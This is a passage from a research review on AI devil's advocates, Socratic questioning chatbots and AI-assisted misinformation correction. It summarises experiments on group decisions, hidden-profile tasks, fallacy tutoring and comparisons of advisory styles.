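The same pattern appears among employees and managers. For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 of them into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and some didn't. The researchers measured how strongly each group sought out information that supported its favoured option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because of its effect on the group's confidence.

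Unlike Nemeth's team, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey let people discuss freely, so the real dissenters may have had better arguments as well as more credibility. Devil's advocacy can still be useful. Greitemeyer and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that such techniques improve the way groups reach decisions. When a team already agrees, its manager can't easily find a sincere dissenter, so assigning a devil's advocate may be the best option.

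### Attacking the AI's advice or the majority's view

Chiang and colleagues tested AI advocates in groups that also had an AI adviser. The 350 participants, in 120 groups of two or three, judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years:

1. Each person read a defendant's profile and made a prediction.
2. The group saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp.
3. The members discussed the case in a text chat, with or without an AI devil's advocate.
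4. Each person made a final prediction, and the majority view became the group's decision.

In the experiment, RiskComp was correct for 62.5% of defendants in most groups, but for only 37.5% of Black defendants with relatively few earlier offences. The researchers had deliberately left that group out of its training data.

The advocate ran on GPT-3.5 and came in four versions. It attacked either RiskComp's prediction or the view most of the group had started with, and it either posted three short criticisms at the beginning or took part in the whole discussion, replying when someone defended its target.

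The choice of target matters only when the majority of the group and RiskComp disagree. If both predict that a defendant will reoffend, either kind of advocate argues that the defendant won't. But if the majority disagrees with RiskComp, an advocate that attacks the majority argues for RiskComp's prediction and can push people towards it. An advocate that attacks RiskComp instead supports the majority's view and gives people reasons not to defer to RiskComp.

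Only the interactive advocate that attacked RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. The evidence for it is weak because, with four versions to compare, one result at p = 0.047 could easily be luck, and the direct comparison between the two targets narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064). Neither version that attacked the majority made a detectable difference.

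The successful advocate was also of little help where groups needed it most. It helped mainly with the kinds of defendants that RiskComp had trained on, and it didn't significantly reduce groups' reliance on wrong predictions. This is unsurprising, since the advocate had RiskComp's prediction but no information about the gap in RiskComp's training data. One group's advocate rightly asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but it had no evidence to answer the question.

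People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 among people whose advocate only criticised RiskComp at the start. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people without an advocate did (3.82 against 4.41). Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. User ratings would again have been a poor guide to which version helped most.

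The experiment also used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. It repeated itself and kept asking about information the group didn't have, until some participants made fun of it or ignored it. A current model would probably do better, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the choice of target than about how well an AI can argue.

### Facts that only one member knows

A hidden-profile task tests whether a group can find an answer that no member could find alone. Researchers divide the facts so that the best option looks worse to each member than it would to someone with all the facts. For example, in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad fact as −1, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2. But each person saw only some of the facts,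 which gave Myloria a score of 3 and Eldoron a score of 1 or 2.

Groups are bad at pooling facts that only some members know. In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among them. As Schulz-Hardt and colleagues explain, groups tend to negotiate between their members' first preferences instead of examining the evidence. They also spend more time on facts that everyone knows, partly because more people can bring them up. Warning members that they have different information doesn't solve the problem.

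Real disagreement does improve group decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate rarely chose the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every member had first preferred a wrong candidate, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. They did better still when one member had preferred the right candidate from the start.

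Assigned disagreement has had more mixed results. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that teams using devil's advocacy made better decisions than teams in free discussion. They also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out, and the researchers warn that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is better hidden. Greitemeyer and colleagues had members take turns arguing for each of three options. Rotating the roles let everyone mention the weaknesses of every option, whereas someone assigned to defend one option throughout would have kept quiet about its weaknesses. These groups discussed more facts than groups in free discussion. With practice, they brought up more of the facts that only one person knew, but their decisions did not improve significantly.

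Two large trials have since tested AI facilitators on hidden-profile tasks, with opposite results. Alsobay and colleagues ran one. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues ran the other, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), and asked groups to choose the best of three candidates for a university post.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 138 groups of three | 281 groups of five |
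| Members' first information | Favoured different candidates | Favoured the same wrong city |
| What the AI did | Summarised, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate | Summarised and prompted quiet members |
| What counted as correct | All three members chose the best candidate | Most members chose the best city |
| Correct without a facilitator | 32.6% | 31% |
| Correct with an AI facilitator | 56.5% | 23% |

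The trial by Córdova and colleagues can't show whether devil's advocacy caused the difference, because no group received objections alone. After each new message, GPT-5 rated how helpful a summary, a nudge or a devil's advocate's objection would be, and sent the highest-rated one if it scored above 70 out of 100. Nearly everyone received a summary, and most people also received an objection. GPT-5 wasn't given the candidates' qualifications, so any benefit came from changing how people used their own information.

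The task was also easier in one respect, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate. These groups therefore began with real disagreement and with someone who leaned towards the right choice, both of which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had found to help.

The scoring method may also have increased the gain. A group counted as a failure if two members chose the best candidate and one didn't, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from winning over the last member rather than from discovering the right candidate. The success rate was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, with 26 of 46 groups succeeding in each case. However, only the groups in which the AI wrote to everyone together revealed significantly more of the private facts about the best candidate than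 groups without AI, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

In the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more facts than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no facilitator. But the GPT-4o groups didn't make better decisions. The fall from 31% to 23% could be due to chance, and a rough calculation gives a plausible range from 23 points worse to 6 points better, which excludes a gain as large as the one in the other trial. Human facilitators didn't improve decisions either.

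If the groups with the AI facilitator had simply added up the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, but only 23% did. Many groups had enough information on the screen and still chose Myloria, the city everyone had liked at the beginning. Asking them for more facts was therefore the wrong remedy. An advocate who argued against Myloria might have made them reconsider, but this facilitator had no instruction to do that.

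### AI that speaks for a minority

An AI could also voice objections that someone in the group already has but is afraid to raise. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, proposed a system in which a member sends a private message to an AI, which rewrites it and posts it as the AI's own opinion. When nobody has sent a message, the AI makes up counterarguments, so that the others can't tell which objections came from a person. The system was meant to make people feel safer disagreeing with their superiors.

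When the team tested the system, the relayed messages had the opposite effect. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a riskier one, and the seniors decided whether the junior would get a bonus. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI only made its own counterarguments, and in the other half it also relayed the junior's messages. Only the junior knew about the relay.

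| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, and one said they felt less like the only person who stood out. When the AI relayed juniors' ideas instead, the juniors watched the seniors dismiss them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only 12 juniors used each version, so the exact differences are uncertain. Groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time, and since neither option was correct, the experiment can't show whether the AI improved anyone's judgment.

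Nemeth's research might have predicted how the relay failed. It presented a colleague's sincere opinion, which is the kind of dissent that works best, as an objection from a machine assigned to object.

### Does an AI count as a real dissenter?

Users seem to see an AI devil's advocate as playing a role, and sometimes seem not to take it seriously. In both experiments, people knew that the objections came from an AI, and Chiang and colleagues displayed their advocate as a red skull. Some participants engaged with the objections and praised them, but others joked about the advocate or ignored it.

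In the fact-checking trials, by contrast, people moved towards an AI's verdict even when it was wrong. The devil's advocate label may explain the difference, because a verdict looks like the AI's own assessment, while a devil's advocate would have objected whatever the evidence showed. But the tasks and models were also very different. A proper test would copy Nemeth's design, which none of these trials did. It would give everyone the same objections from an AI but tell only half of them that the AI had been assigned to disagree. Even if the label did weaken objections, hiding it from users would be deceptive.

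### When opposition helps and what it costs

There is little evidence on what a devil's advocate should attack, but it favours attacking whatever people are about to accept without checking. That may well be the AI's advice when a group has an AI adviser, and it is the early favourite when a group agreed before comparing the options. Attacking a view that people have already considered carefully is less useful.

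None of these trials compared different timings for the same advocate. Chiang and colleagues introduced the advocate after everyone had made a prediction, Córdova and colleagues' AI was more likely to object when people agreed quickly, and Lee and colleagues' AI spoke after every eight messages. It seems sensible for the advocate to object after people have recorded their own view, so that the objection doesn't replace their thinking, but before they have publicly committed themselves. Objections on a fixed schedule can easily interrupt a discussion that is going well.

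The advocate also needs specific information to support its objections. RiskComp's critic would have been far more useful with information about which defendants were missing from the training data. In the mask example, the measurements of leaks would give a user a specific reason to think again, unlike the question "have you considered that you might be wrong?"

The cost is that an advocate who always opposes the user is wrong whenever the user was right. Hidden-profile tasks can't reveal this, because researchers design them so that the obvious choice is wrong. On true-or-false claims, if *p* is the share that people judge correctly at first, opposition changes their accuracy by:

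> (1 − *p*) × beneficial reversal rate − *p* × harmful reversal rate

In the COVID-19 trial by Rahman and colleagues, when the lone consultant argued against a judge's first answer, 74.7% of wrong judgments became right and 50.7% of right ones became wrong. These rates are a rough guide, but if they held, always arguing against the first answer would help only people who start out right on fewer than about 60% of claims. Someone who started out right on 80% of claims would end up right on about 54%.

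Labelling the AI as a devil's advocate would probably reduce both kinds of reversal. The label would help only if it reduced the influence of bad arguments more than that of good ones, as with warnings about a chatbot's political bias. The experiments with human advocates didn't measure this. Until someone does, an assistant should be more willing to play devil's advocate when a user is guessing than when the user has good evidence, and it should then say honestly how strong its objection is.

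Córdova and colleagues note that their task had a decisive set of facts to uncover, and that many real decisions don't. A devil's advocate might still help people reach a better-considered opinion on unsettled questions or questions of value, but the scores in these experiments couldn't confirm it.

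## Socratic questioning and what users learn from it

A Socratic questioner tries to get the user to find the objection that a devil's advocate would state. Questioning takes longer and may not be the best way to correct a belief on the spot. Sabouri and colleagues, for example, got their largest gains in accuracy from two other styles. The main argument for questioning is that it teaches, because someone who has worked out what is wrong with one claim should be better at judging the next one alone. One experiment has shown that questions help people notice faulty reasoning, but trials that retested people after conversations with a chatbot have found no lasting improvement.

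### From a reason to a question

The method has four steps:

1. The assistant asks why the user believes the claim.
2. It looks for the weakest step between that reason and the claim.
3. It asks a question that makes the user examine that step.
4. It responds to the answer, either by moving on or by asking something narrower.

Suppose a user says that surgical masks block aerosols better than cloth ones because hospitals use them. Hospitals do use them, but the user is assuming that hospitals choose masks only for how well they block aerosols. The assistant might ask, "What else would a hospital want from a mask?" If the user remembers that surgical masks also have to stop splashes of blood, they can see that a hospital's choice is poor evidence about aerosols. If they don't know, the assistant needs to ask an easier question or supply the fact. It also has to make clear that the claim is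 still mostly true, so that the user doesn't reject it just because this argument for it failed.

Finding the weak step is difficult because people often leave it unstated. To locate it, *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an argument into three parts, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The claim is what the person wants to establish, the grounds are the evidence for it, and the warrant is the assumption that connects the two. In the mask example, the grounds are that hospitals use surgical masks, and the warrant is that hospitals use whatever blocks aerosols best. Someone can check their grounds carefully without thinking about the warrant, so the warrant is a good thing to ask about.

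### Open and leading questions

An open question, such as "Why do hospitals use surgical masks?", doesn't favour any answer, whereas a leading question contains the answer the assistant wants. "Does a hospital's use of a mask prove that it blocks aerosols best?" is leading because hardly anyone would say yes. One test is whether someone who knew nothing about masks could guess the expected answer. If they could, a correct reply is no evidence that the user has thought about the claim.

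Leading questions are easier to answer and bring the user to the weak step in an argument faster. Like a fact-check, they also convey the assistant's verdict, but they don't state a conclusion or evidence that the user could check. If the assistant is wrong, the user may mistake its error for their own idea. Open questions carry less of this risk, but a user can answer one by repeating a false belief.

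An assistant that only asks questions still has to get its facts right, because questions can contain factual errors. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions to help clinicians think about a computer's treatment predictions. A few of the questions mentioned measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data.

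### Explanations turned into questions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested whether an AI's explanation works better as a question. Their 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid, meaning the conclusion follows from the reasons given. The researchers compared no feedback, an AI's assessment with an ordinary explanation, and a question the AI built from the same kind of information.

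Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the items, a statement that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, on the grounds that Britain had repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill in Britain means that other government actions would fail too.

MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people recognised logically flawed statements significantly better when an AI asked them questions than when they received explanations or no feedback. The questions also made people want more information before they made up their minds.

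The Equality Bill question is leading, and the AI in the experiment was always right, so people could have done well just by following its hints. But hints don't fully explain the result, because the explanations pointed to the right answer at least as plainly and people did worse with them. Having to answer a question probably made some participants think harder. The experiment can't show how they would have coped with an AI that sometimes asked misleading questions. The improvement on flawed statements could also mean that the questions made people more suspicious of arguments in general.

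Spotting a fallacy is also an unusually good task for questions, because everything a person needs is in the statement. Most disputed claims require outside knowledge, as the Equality Bill item shows. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force when the experiment took place, so the reason given in the statement was false. Someone could answer the AI's question perfectly, call the argument invalid, and still come away believing that Britain had repealed its equality law, because reflecting on the wording could not reveal that error.

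### A chatbot that teaches fallacies

Danry's participants saw a single question about each statement. Shi and colleagues have since built LFTutor, a chatbot that discusses one fallacious argument with a learner over many turns. It first checks whether the learner has raised a new point or is repeating an old one, in which case it asks for a different argument. Otherwise, it chooses its next move according to what the learner's reply lacks:

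| The learner's reply | LFTutor's next move |
|---|---|
| Asks what is wrong with the argument | Explains the flaw |
| Makes a claim without evidence | Asks for evidence |
| Gives evidence but no link to the claim | Asks about the assumption |
| Gives a complete but flawed argument | Refutes it |

In one example, a learner thinks a politician is unfit for office because the politician's friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor prompts the learner for cases in which the friend's actions directly harmed the politician's performance. The question is only partly leading because such cases might exist, and the learner has to look for them.

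Only two of the four moves are questions. Shi and colleagues added the other two, explanation and refutation, because ordinary language models make poor tutors without more structure. When GPT-4o played both tutor and learner in a pilot study, the tutor repeated the learner's words without adding anything in 60% of the conversations, never explicitly challenged the learner in 53%, and wandered off the subject in 35%. In 90%, it relied on a single strategy, suggesting that the learner consider the wider context and a balance of perspectives. A developer who just tells a model to be Socratic may well get this kind of vague encouragement.

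LFTutor did better than ordinary models both in tests with simulated learners and in ratings by 20 people who tried it. These scores measure how well it avoids the faults found in the pilot study and how people rate it as a tutor. They don't measure whether anyone became better at spotting fallacies, which would require testing people on new arguments before and after the lessons.

LFTutor's lessons also start from the assumption that the learner is wrong. The researchers used arguments from US presidential debates that had already been labeled with a fallacy, and they count it as a fault if the tutor changes its position. That is reasonable for teaching with known examples, but on a contested claim the user might be right, and a tutor that can't change its position would then be questioning them out of a correct belief.

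### A month with a persuasive chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, spent a month testing whether conversations with an AI build skill, although their AI was meant to persuade people, not to question them. They recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed three sessions two weeks apart and passed the attention checks. Each session worked as follows:

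1. Participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake.
2. They discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to talk people out of wrong answers and to reinforce right ones.
3. They judged the same four items again.
4. They judged four new items without the AI.

The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. That isn't surprising, since the researchers had removed the items their system got wrong, and people who started with a wrong answer switched in 81% of the conversations. But on the new items, which people judged alone, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all the decline was on fake items, and people recognised real news about as well as before.

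This decline could have causes other than growing dependence on the AI. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that did the same tasks without an AI. People may have made less effort by their third session, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. If the AI did harm people's judgment, much of the harm may have been a temporary loss of vigilance right after using it. The evidence for a lack of improvement is stronger than the evidence for a decline.

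Even experts may become dependent on AI. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer without help after using an AI tool for it. However, that tool classified images, and an AI that asks questions leaves people with more of the work.

### Did the questions help?

GPT-4o asked questions while persuading people, so Rani and colleagues examined whether questions were associated with better judgment of fake items. They used a language model to classify the conversations by 21 strategies, such as asking guiding questions, pointing out image flaws and playing devil's advocate. They then correlated each common strategy with accuracy. A correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship.

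Guiding questions correlated with lower accuracy while people had the AI's help (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy when they judged new items alone afterwards (r = 0.29). Only the second correlation was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.047). Devil's advocacy had a strong negative correlation with accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.56) and a weaker one afterwards (r = −0.24). Rani and colleagues suggest that guiding questions slow people down at first but teach them something.

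The evidence for this is weak. Among about 20 strategies, we would expect one to reach p < 0.05 by chance. The researchers also didn't assign the questions at random, so the AI may have asked more of them when people were already thinking carefully. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy *before* the day's conversations, which fits that explanation better than the idea that the questions taught people something. That day's questions couldn't have improved answers people had already given, though questions from earlier sessions might have helped.

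Participants' own impressions don't establish what they learned either. Rani and colleagues describe 18 of the 67 participants as doubting the AI at first and then gaining confidence in it. By the end, one of the 18 credited it with teaching them to compare several sources, but the sample's unassisted accuracy had fallen overall. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* cites another experiment, in which people who got political information from a chatbot thought they had learned more than people who read the same content as a list, but were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

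### Questions followed by a verdict

*Chatbot Engagement* also reports the closest thing to a direct test of whether a chatbot's questions build skill. More than 4,000 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs with misleading captions, a common form of misinformation that is hard to spot because the image is unaltered. One photograph showed Amish people at a parade in Ohio in 2020, and the caption said that more than 200,000 Amish voters in Pennsylvania had registered to vote for Trump in 2024.

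The researchers randomly assigned people to receive no correction, links to sources, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot. Following a script, the chatbot asked people to describe the photograph and say whether it matched the claim, then to compare the claim with the photograph's original caption and source. It then summarised the findings and gave a verdict. About a week later, 2,142 participants judged captions again without help, including some they hadn't seen before.

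| Correction | Accuracy of belief straight after (1–5) | Willingness to share false claims (1–5) | Change in accuracy over the week, compared with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 2.70 | – |
| Links | 3.22 | 2.54 | +0.02 |
| Written explanation | 3.23 | 2.56 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot | 3.27 | 2.54 | −0.10 |

The chatbot was the only correction that significantly improved the accuracy of people's beliefs straight away, but only by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. It beat the written explanation by just 0.03 points, which could easily be due to chance. All three corrections made people less willing to share false claims, and the chatbot did no better at this than a few links. The chatbot also gave a verdict at the end of the conversation, so some of its effect may have come from that and not from its questions.

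After a week, people who had used the chatbot had no advantage. The researchers argue that it probably left people slightly worse at judging claims, especially in India, where accuracy also declined on claims the chatbot had never discussed. But the evidence for harm is thin. The overall decline of 0.10 points narrowly missed significance (p = 0.09), and the researchers found no evidence that the effect differed between countries, so it is risky to focus on the country with the worst result.

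The decline also partly reflects how the researchers calculated it. The chatbot group was 0.06 points ahead straight after the correction. If that lead had disappeared, the group would have shown a relative decline of 0.06 points while doing no worse than people who had received no correction. Only the remaining 0.04 would suggest harm, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The links and the written explanation had produced almost no gain in accuracy, so there was little gain to lose.

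The published transcripts suggest why people learned so little. When the chatbot asked one American what was in the Amish photograph, they replied, "I believe that was a good topic," and the chatbot moved on to its next question anyway. An Indian participant answered a question about the evidence with "Yeah right", and the chatbot thanked them for sharing their thoughts. Two transcripts can't represent thousands of conversations, but they show that when an assistant skips the fourth step of the method, the user never has to do the reasoning, even if the assistant asks the right questions in the right order.

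The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that one scripted conversation doesn't teach people to check photographs. It is weaker evidence about a tutor that notices when a user hasn't answered the question. The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that some participants found slow and repetitive.

### Other ways to build skill

An AI may be able to teach people without asking them questions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested an AI that predicted how a person would approach a task and explained how its own reasoning differed. Compared with ordinary explanations, these significantly improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate.

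For the mask claim, a contrastive explanation might read, "You may be comparing the two materials, but what matters here is how much air gets around the edge of the mask." Like a good Socratic question, it addresses the step the user is likely to get wrong, but it still works if the user can't find the mistake. The experiment measured skill at a decision task, and nobody has yet shown that the same approach works for disputed claims.

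One conversation may also be too little teaching to have an effect. *Chatbot Engagement* cites a field experiment in India in which an hour of face-to-face media-literacy training made no measurable difference to people's ability to identify misinformation. But Rani and colleagues cite research in which lessons on informal fallacies made people better at detecting fake news, and lessons in lateral reading also seem to help. Those courses give people a method to learn and practise, which a user who asks a chatbot about one photograph doesn't get.

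The paper on the three-country trial proposes a design closer to a course. The chatbot would demonstrate the whole check once, then leave out more steps with each new claim, over several sessions. With the first photograph, it might find the original caption and show how it differs from the false one. With the second, it would ask the user to find the caption. By the fourth or fifth, it would only ask whether the user believes the claim and why. Educators call this gradual withdrawal of help "fading".

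The chatbot in the trial led people through every step, but the trial then tested them without it. Fading, or gradually withdrawing the chatbot's help, would fix this mismatch. The Althea trial also gives some support to fading, since people who had practised by searching for themselves did best later, though how much better they did is uncertain.

A fair test would compare fading both with plain explanations over the same number of sessions and with practice alone. None of the trials described here made either comparison.

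### When users can answer

Fischer and colleagues asked six spine specialists about a system that adds questions to predictions about treatments for back pain. The questions included whether a patient's age of 47 mattered and when the patient had last had surgery. The specialists didn't find them particularly helpful, because they already routinely considered earlier operations and thought age less important. They thought the questions could be useful at the end of a long day, when a clinician might forget to check something, or for a novice who might otherwise just follow the prediction.

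A question helps when the user has missed something but knows enough to find it. Experts may not have missed anything, while beginners may not know enough. For example, someone without medical training who asks whether a vaccine is safe can't answer a question about the design of its trials, and will learn nothing from being asked. The specialists also wanted questions they could answer and act on without much effort.

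An assistant can often make a question answerable by supplying the facts first. For the mask claim, it could tell the user that the material of a surgical mask catches nearly all fine particles but that the mask stops far fewer when someone wears it, then ask how the other particles get through. The user needs no special knowledge to think of the gaps at the edges. Working this out might help them remember to ask about fit the next time they see a figure for a filter's efficiency, though the trials haven't tested whether it does.

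If the user has tried and is still stuck, the assistant should give the answer and explain the step the user missed, because more questions would only withhold help. It should also answer directly when the user is in a hurry, or has asked a plain question and shown no wish for a lesson. In those cases, asking more questions when it knows the answer wastes the user's time and may suggest that a settled claim is still open.

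Questions of value are easier to answer in one respect, because users already know what matters to them. An assistant could ask an opponent of compulsory masks on buses whether they would still object if the rule halved the number of infections. If they say no, their objection depends on a fact they can look up. If they say yes, they object on principle, and more evidence about filtration won't change their mind. The choice of questions can still steer people, so the assistant should be just as ready to ask a supporter how small the benefit would have to be before they gave up the rule.

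## Experiments that compare several styles

The gains that each style produced in its own trials can't be used to rank the styles because they aren't comparable. Debate raised accuracy on COVID-19 claims by about 7 percentage points, tailored rebuttals lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12–17 points out of 100, and the scripted questioning chatbot made beliefs about photographs more accurate by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. The debate figure counts correct answers, while the rebuttal figure measures movement away from theories that people had named because they believed them, so their belief had plenty of room to fall.

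The comparison groups also differ. Debate looked best when compared with a lone advocate that argued for the wrong answer half the time, as in the trial by Rahman and colleagues, whereas the rebuttals were compared with small talk. The models range from GPT-3 to GPT-5.2.

Studies of AI fact-checking can measure different things. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on eight claims, with an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither. In a pilot, people had read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers stopped asking whether the claim was true. Participants instead chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", so their choices can't be compared with scores for judging claims true or false. Whichever explanation they saw, people rated the evidence as the most useful information.

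A fair comparison has to vary the style and keep the task the same. Only a few experiments do this, and most of them are small.

### Eight kinds of advice on one task

Sabouri and colleagues tested the widest range of styles. They had 98 people judge 40 general-knowledge claims as true or false. After a first answer, participants could ask one of eight advisers for help and then revise their answer and their confidence. Neutral animal pictures represented the advisers, so participants didn't know in advance which style they would get.

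| Adviser | What it did | Did accuracy improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Stated the most important fact | Yes |
| Scaffold Explanation | Reasoned in steps: the Great Wall had to withstand swords and spears, so it didn't need reinforced concrete | Yes, by 21.6 points |
| Triggering Distrust | Mixed facts with absurdities, such as noble gases being generous members of society | Yes, by 17.7 points |
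| Information Distortion | Left out the key detail: Martin Van Buren was a US president, but not which one | Yes, by 13.2 points |
| Intentional Misleading | Argued for a false reading of the claim | Yes, slightly |
| Alternative Framing | Drew attention to side details, such as what the discoverer of nitrogen called it | Not significantly (10.3 points) |
| Interpretive Alternative | Raised competing readings: Ty Cobb was born in Narrows, Georgia, but was that part of Atlanta? | Not significantly |
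| Socratic Questioning | Asked about the missing fact | No |

Overall, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.3%. Oracle and Scaffold Explanation did best, though the paper is inconsistent about which came first. Socratic Questioning took 18 seconds longer per claim than Oracle and produced no detectable gain (p = 0.57). Confidence rose with every adviser, including those that didn't make people more accurate.

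The paper reports 55.8% for Oracle, 6.7% for Socratic Questioning and 33.1% on average. According to the chart's caption, these are net shares, meaning revisions towards the truth minus revisions away from it, but the text treats them as the share of changed answers that ended up correct. If every revision went one way or the other, the net shares imply that about 78% of revisions after Oracle's advice moved towards the truth, compared with 53% after Socratic questions and 67% on average. Socratic questions therefore moved people in the right direction about as often as the wrong one, which is poor but much better than if only 6.7% of changed answers had ended up correct.

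Many of these revisions were probably changes in confidence rather than switches between "true" and "false". Triggering Distrust had a net share of 52.8%, and people revised their answers at least 62.8% of the time with every adviser. If all the revisions had been switches, people's accuracy with Triggering Distrust would have risen by at least 33 points, nearly twice the reported gain. The percentages also leave out everyone who kept their answer, and people asked for advice in only 77.1% of cases.

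### Why the questions failed

No AI took part in this experiment. The researchers wrote the advice by hand, starting from Wikipedia passages that settled each claim. Oracle therefore always had the decisive fact, which no assistant is guaranteed to have on breaking news. Oracle stated that fact and left the user to judge whether the claim was true, so its success supports showing good evidence at least as much as it supports giving verdicts.

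The Socratic adviser, by contrast, usually withheld the fact, as when it asked how Nike and ASICS are connected. Participants started out barely better than chance, so many of them probably couldn't answer such questions, and the adviser didn't follow up when they were stuck. The result is a good reason not to ask people a single question about a fact they don't know, but it doesn't show how well a tutor that supplies the facts first would do.

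Each adviser also had its own five claims, the same five for every participant. An adviser with five easy claims would look better than it was, although the researchers chose claims of similar difficulty. A bigger problem was that 26 of the 40 claims were false, so a person who answered "false" every time would have scored 65%, well above what participants managed alone. An adviser could therefore have raised accuracy merely by making people suspicious. The mix of true and false claims also differed between advisers, because 14 true claims can't be divided equally among eight.

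That may explain why the deceptive advisers did so well. Neither Triggering Distrust nor Information Distortion differed significantly from Oracle in final accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people who noticed the bad advice may have examined the claims more carefully, but they think a general lean towards "false" is a simpler explanation. The absurd adviser also included the correct facts among its jokes. Participants learned after each claim whether they had been right, and this feedback could have taught them how to interpret each adviser.

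Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which advisers helped. They ranked Alternative Framing first and Oracle in the middle, although Alternative Framing's gain wasn't significant. Several disliked being asked questions.

### Recommender, analyst and devil's advocate

The rhetorical-patterns study had no AI that made ordinary mistakes, so it can't show how accuracy changes the value of each style. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this. Its 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People working alone got about 80% right. Some participants had an AI that was right 90% of the time and others had one that was right 65% of the time, and the researchers told them which they had.

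The AI played one of three roles after each person's first answer:

- The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyst highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as likely, without recommending one.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the person's answer and suggested an alternative, even when the AI's own prediction matched that answer.

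With the 90% AI, the recommender led to more correct answers than either other role. With the 65% AI, the analyst did best on average, but its lead was significant only over the devil's advocate. So the recommender lost its advantage with the 65% AI, but the experiment doesn't show that the analyst was better.

When the weaker AI was wrong, people made fewer mistakes if it analysed or objected than if it made a recommendation. When the stronger AI was right, people made the fewest mistakes if it made a recommendation. The devil's advocate made people miss more correct answers with both AIs, and people were reluctant to keep using it.

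These results come from about 23 people per group. The AI's "analysis" was a set of words highlighted by simple text classifiers, not an argument. The two accuracy levels used different classifiers, so the quality of the highlighting may have changed along with the accuracy. An accuracy of 65% was low only relative to the users, who would have done better by ignoring the AI.

### Criticising the user's own reasons

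A devil's advocate opposes an answer without knowing why the person gave it. Tian and colleagues built a system that examines the reasons. In their experiment, 402 people predicted whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Those with the critique system chose a price band, selected the features that had persuaded them, such as living area, and stated their confidence. The AI then calculated how its own confidence in their answer would change if they had considered one more feature:

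> change = P(user's answer, given the user's reasons and the new feature) − P(user's answer, given the user's reasons)

In the paper's illustration, a person predicts a high price because of the living area and the overall condition. From those two features alone, the AI would be 67% confident in that answer, and adding the number of bedrooms raises this to 78%. The system treats a change of more than 4 points in either direction as a sign that the person has overlooked something. It asks the person how considering the bedrooms would affect their confidence, then shows its own estimate of the effect and what the sales data suggest. It runs the same test in reverse to find unreliable reasons. It also presents the best case for a different price band, but it never reveals its own prediction.

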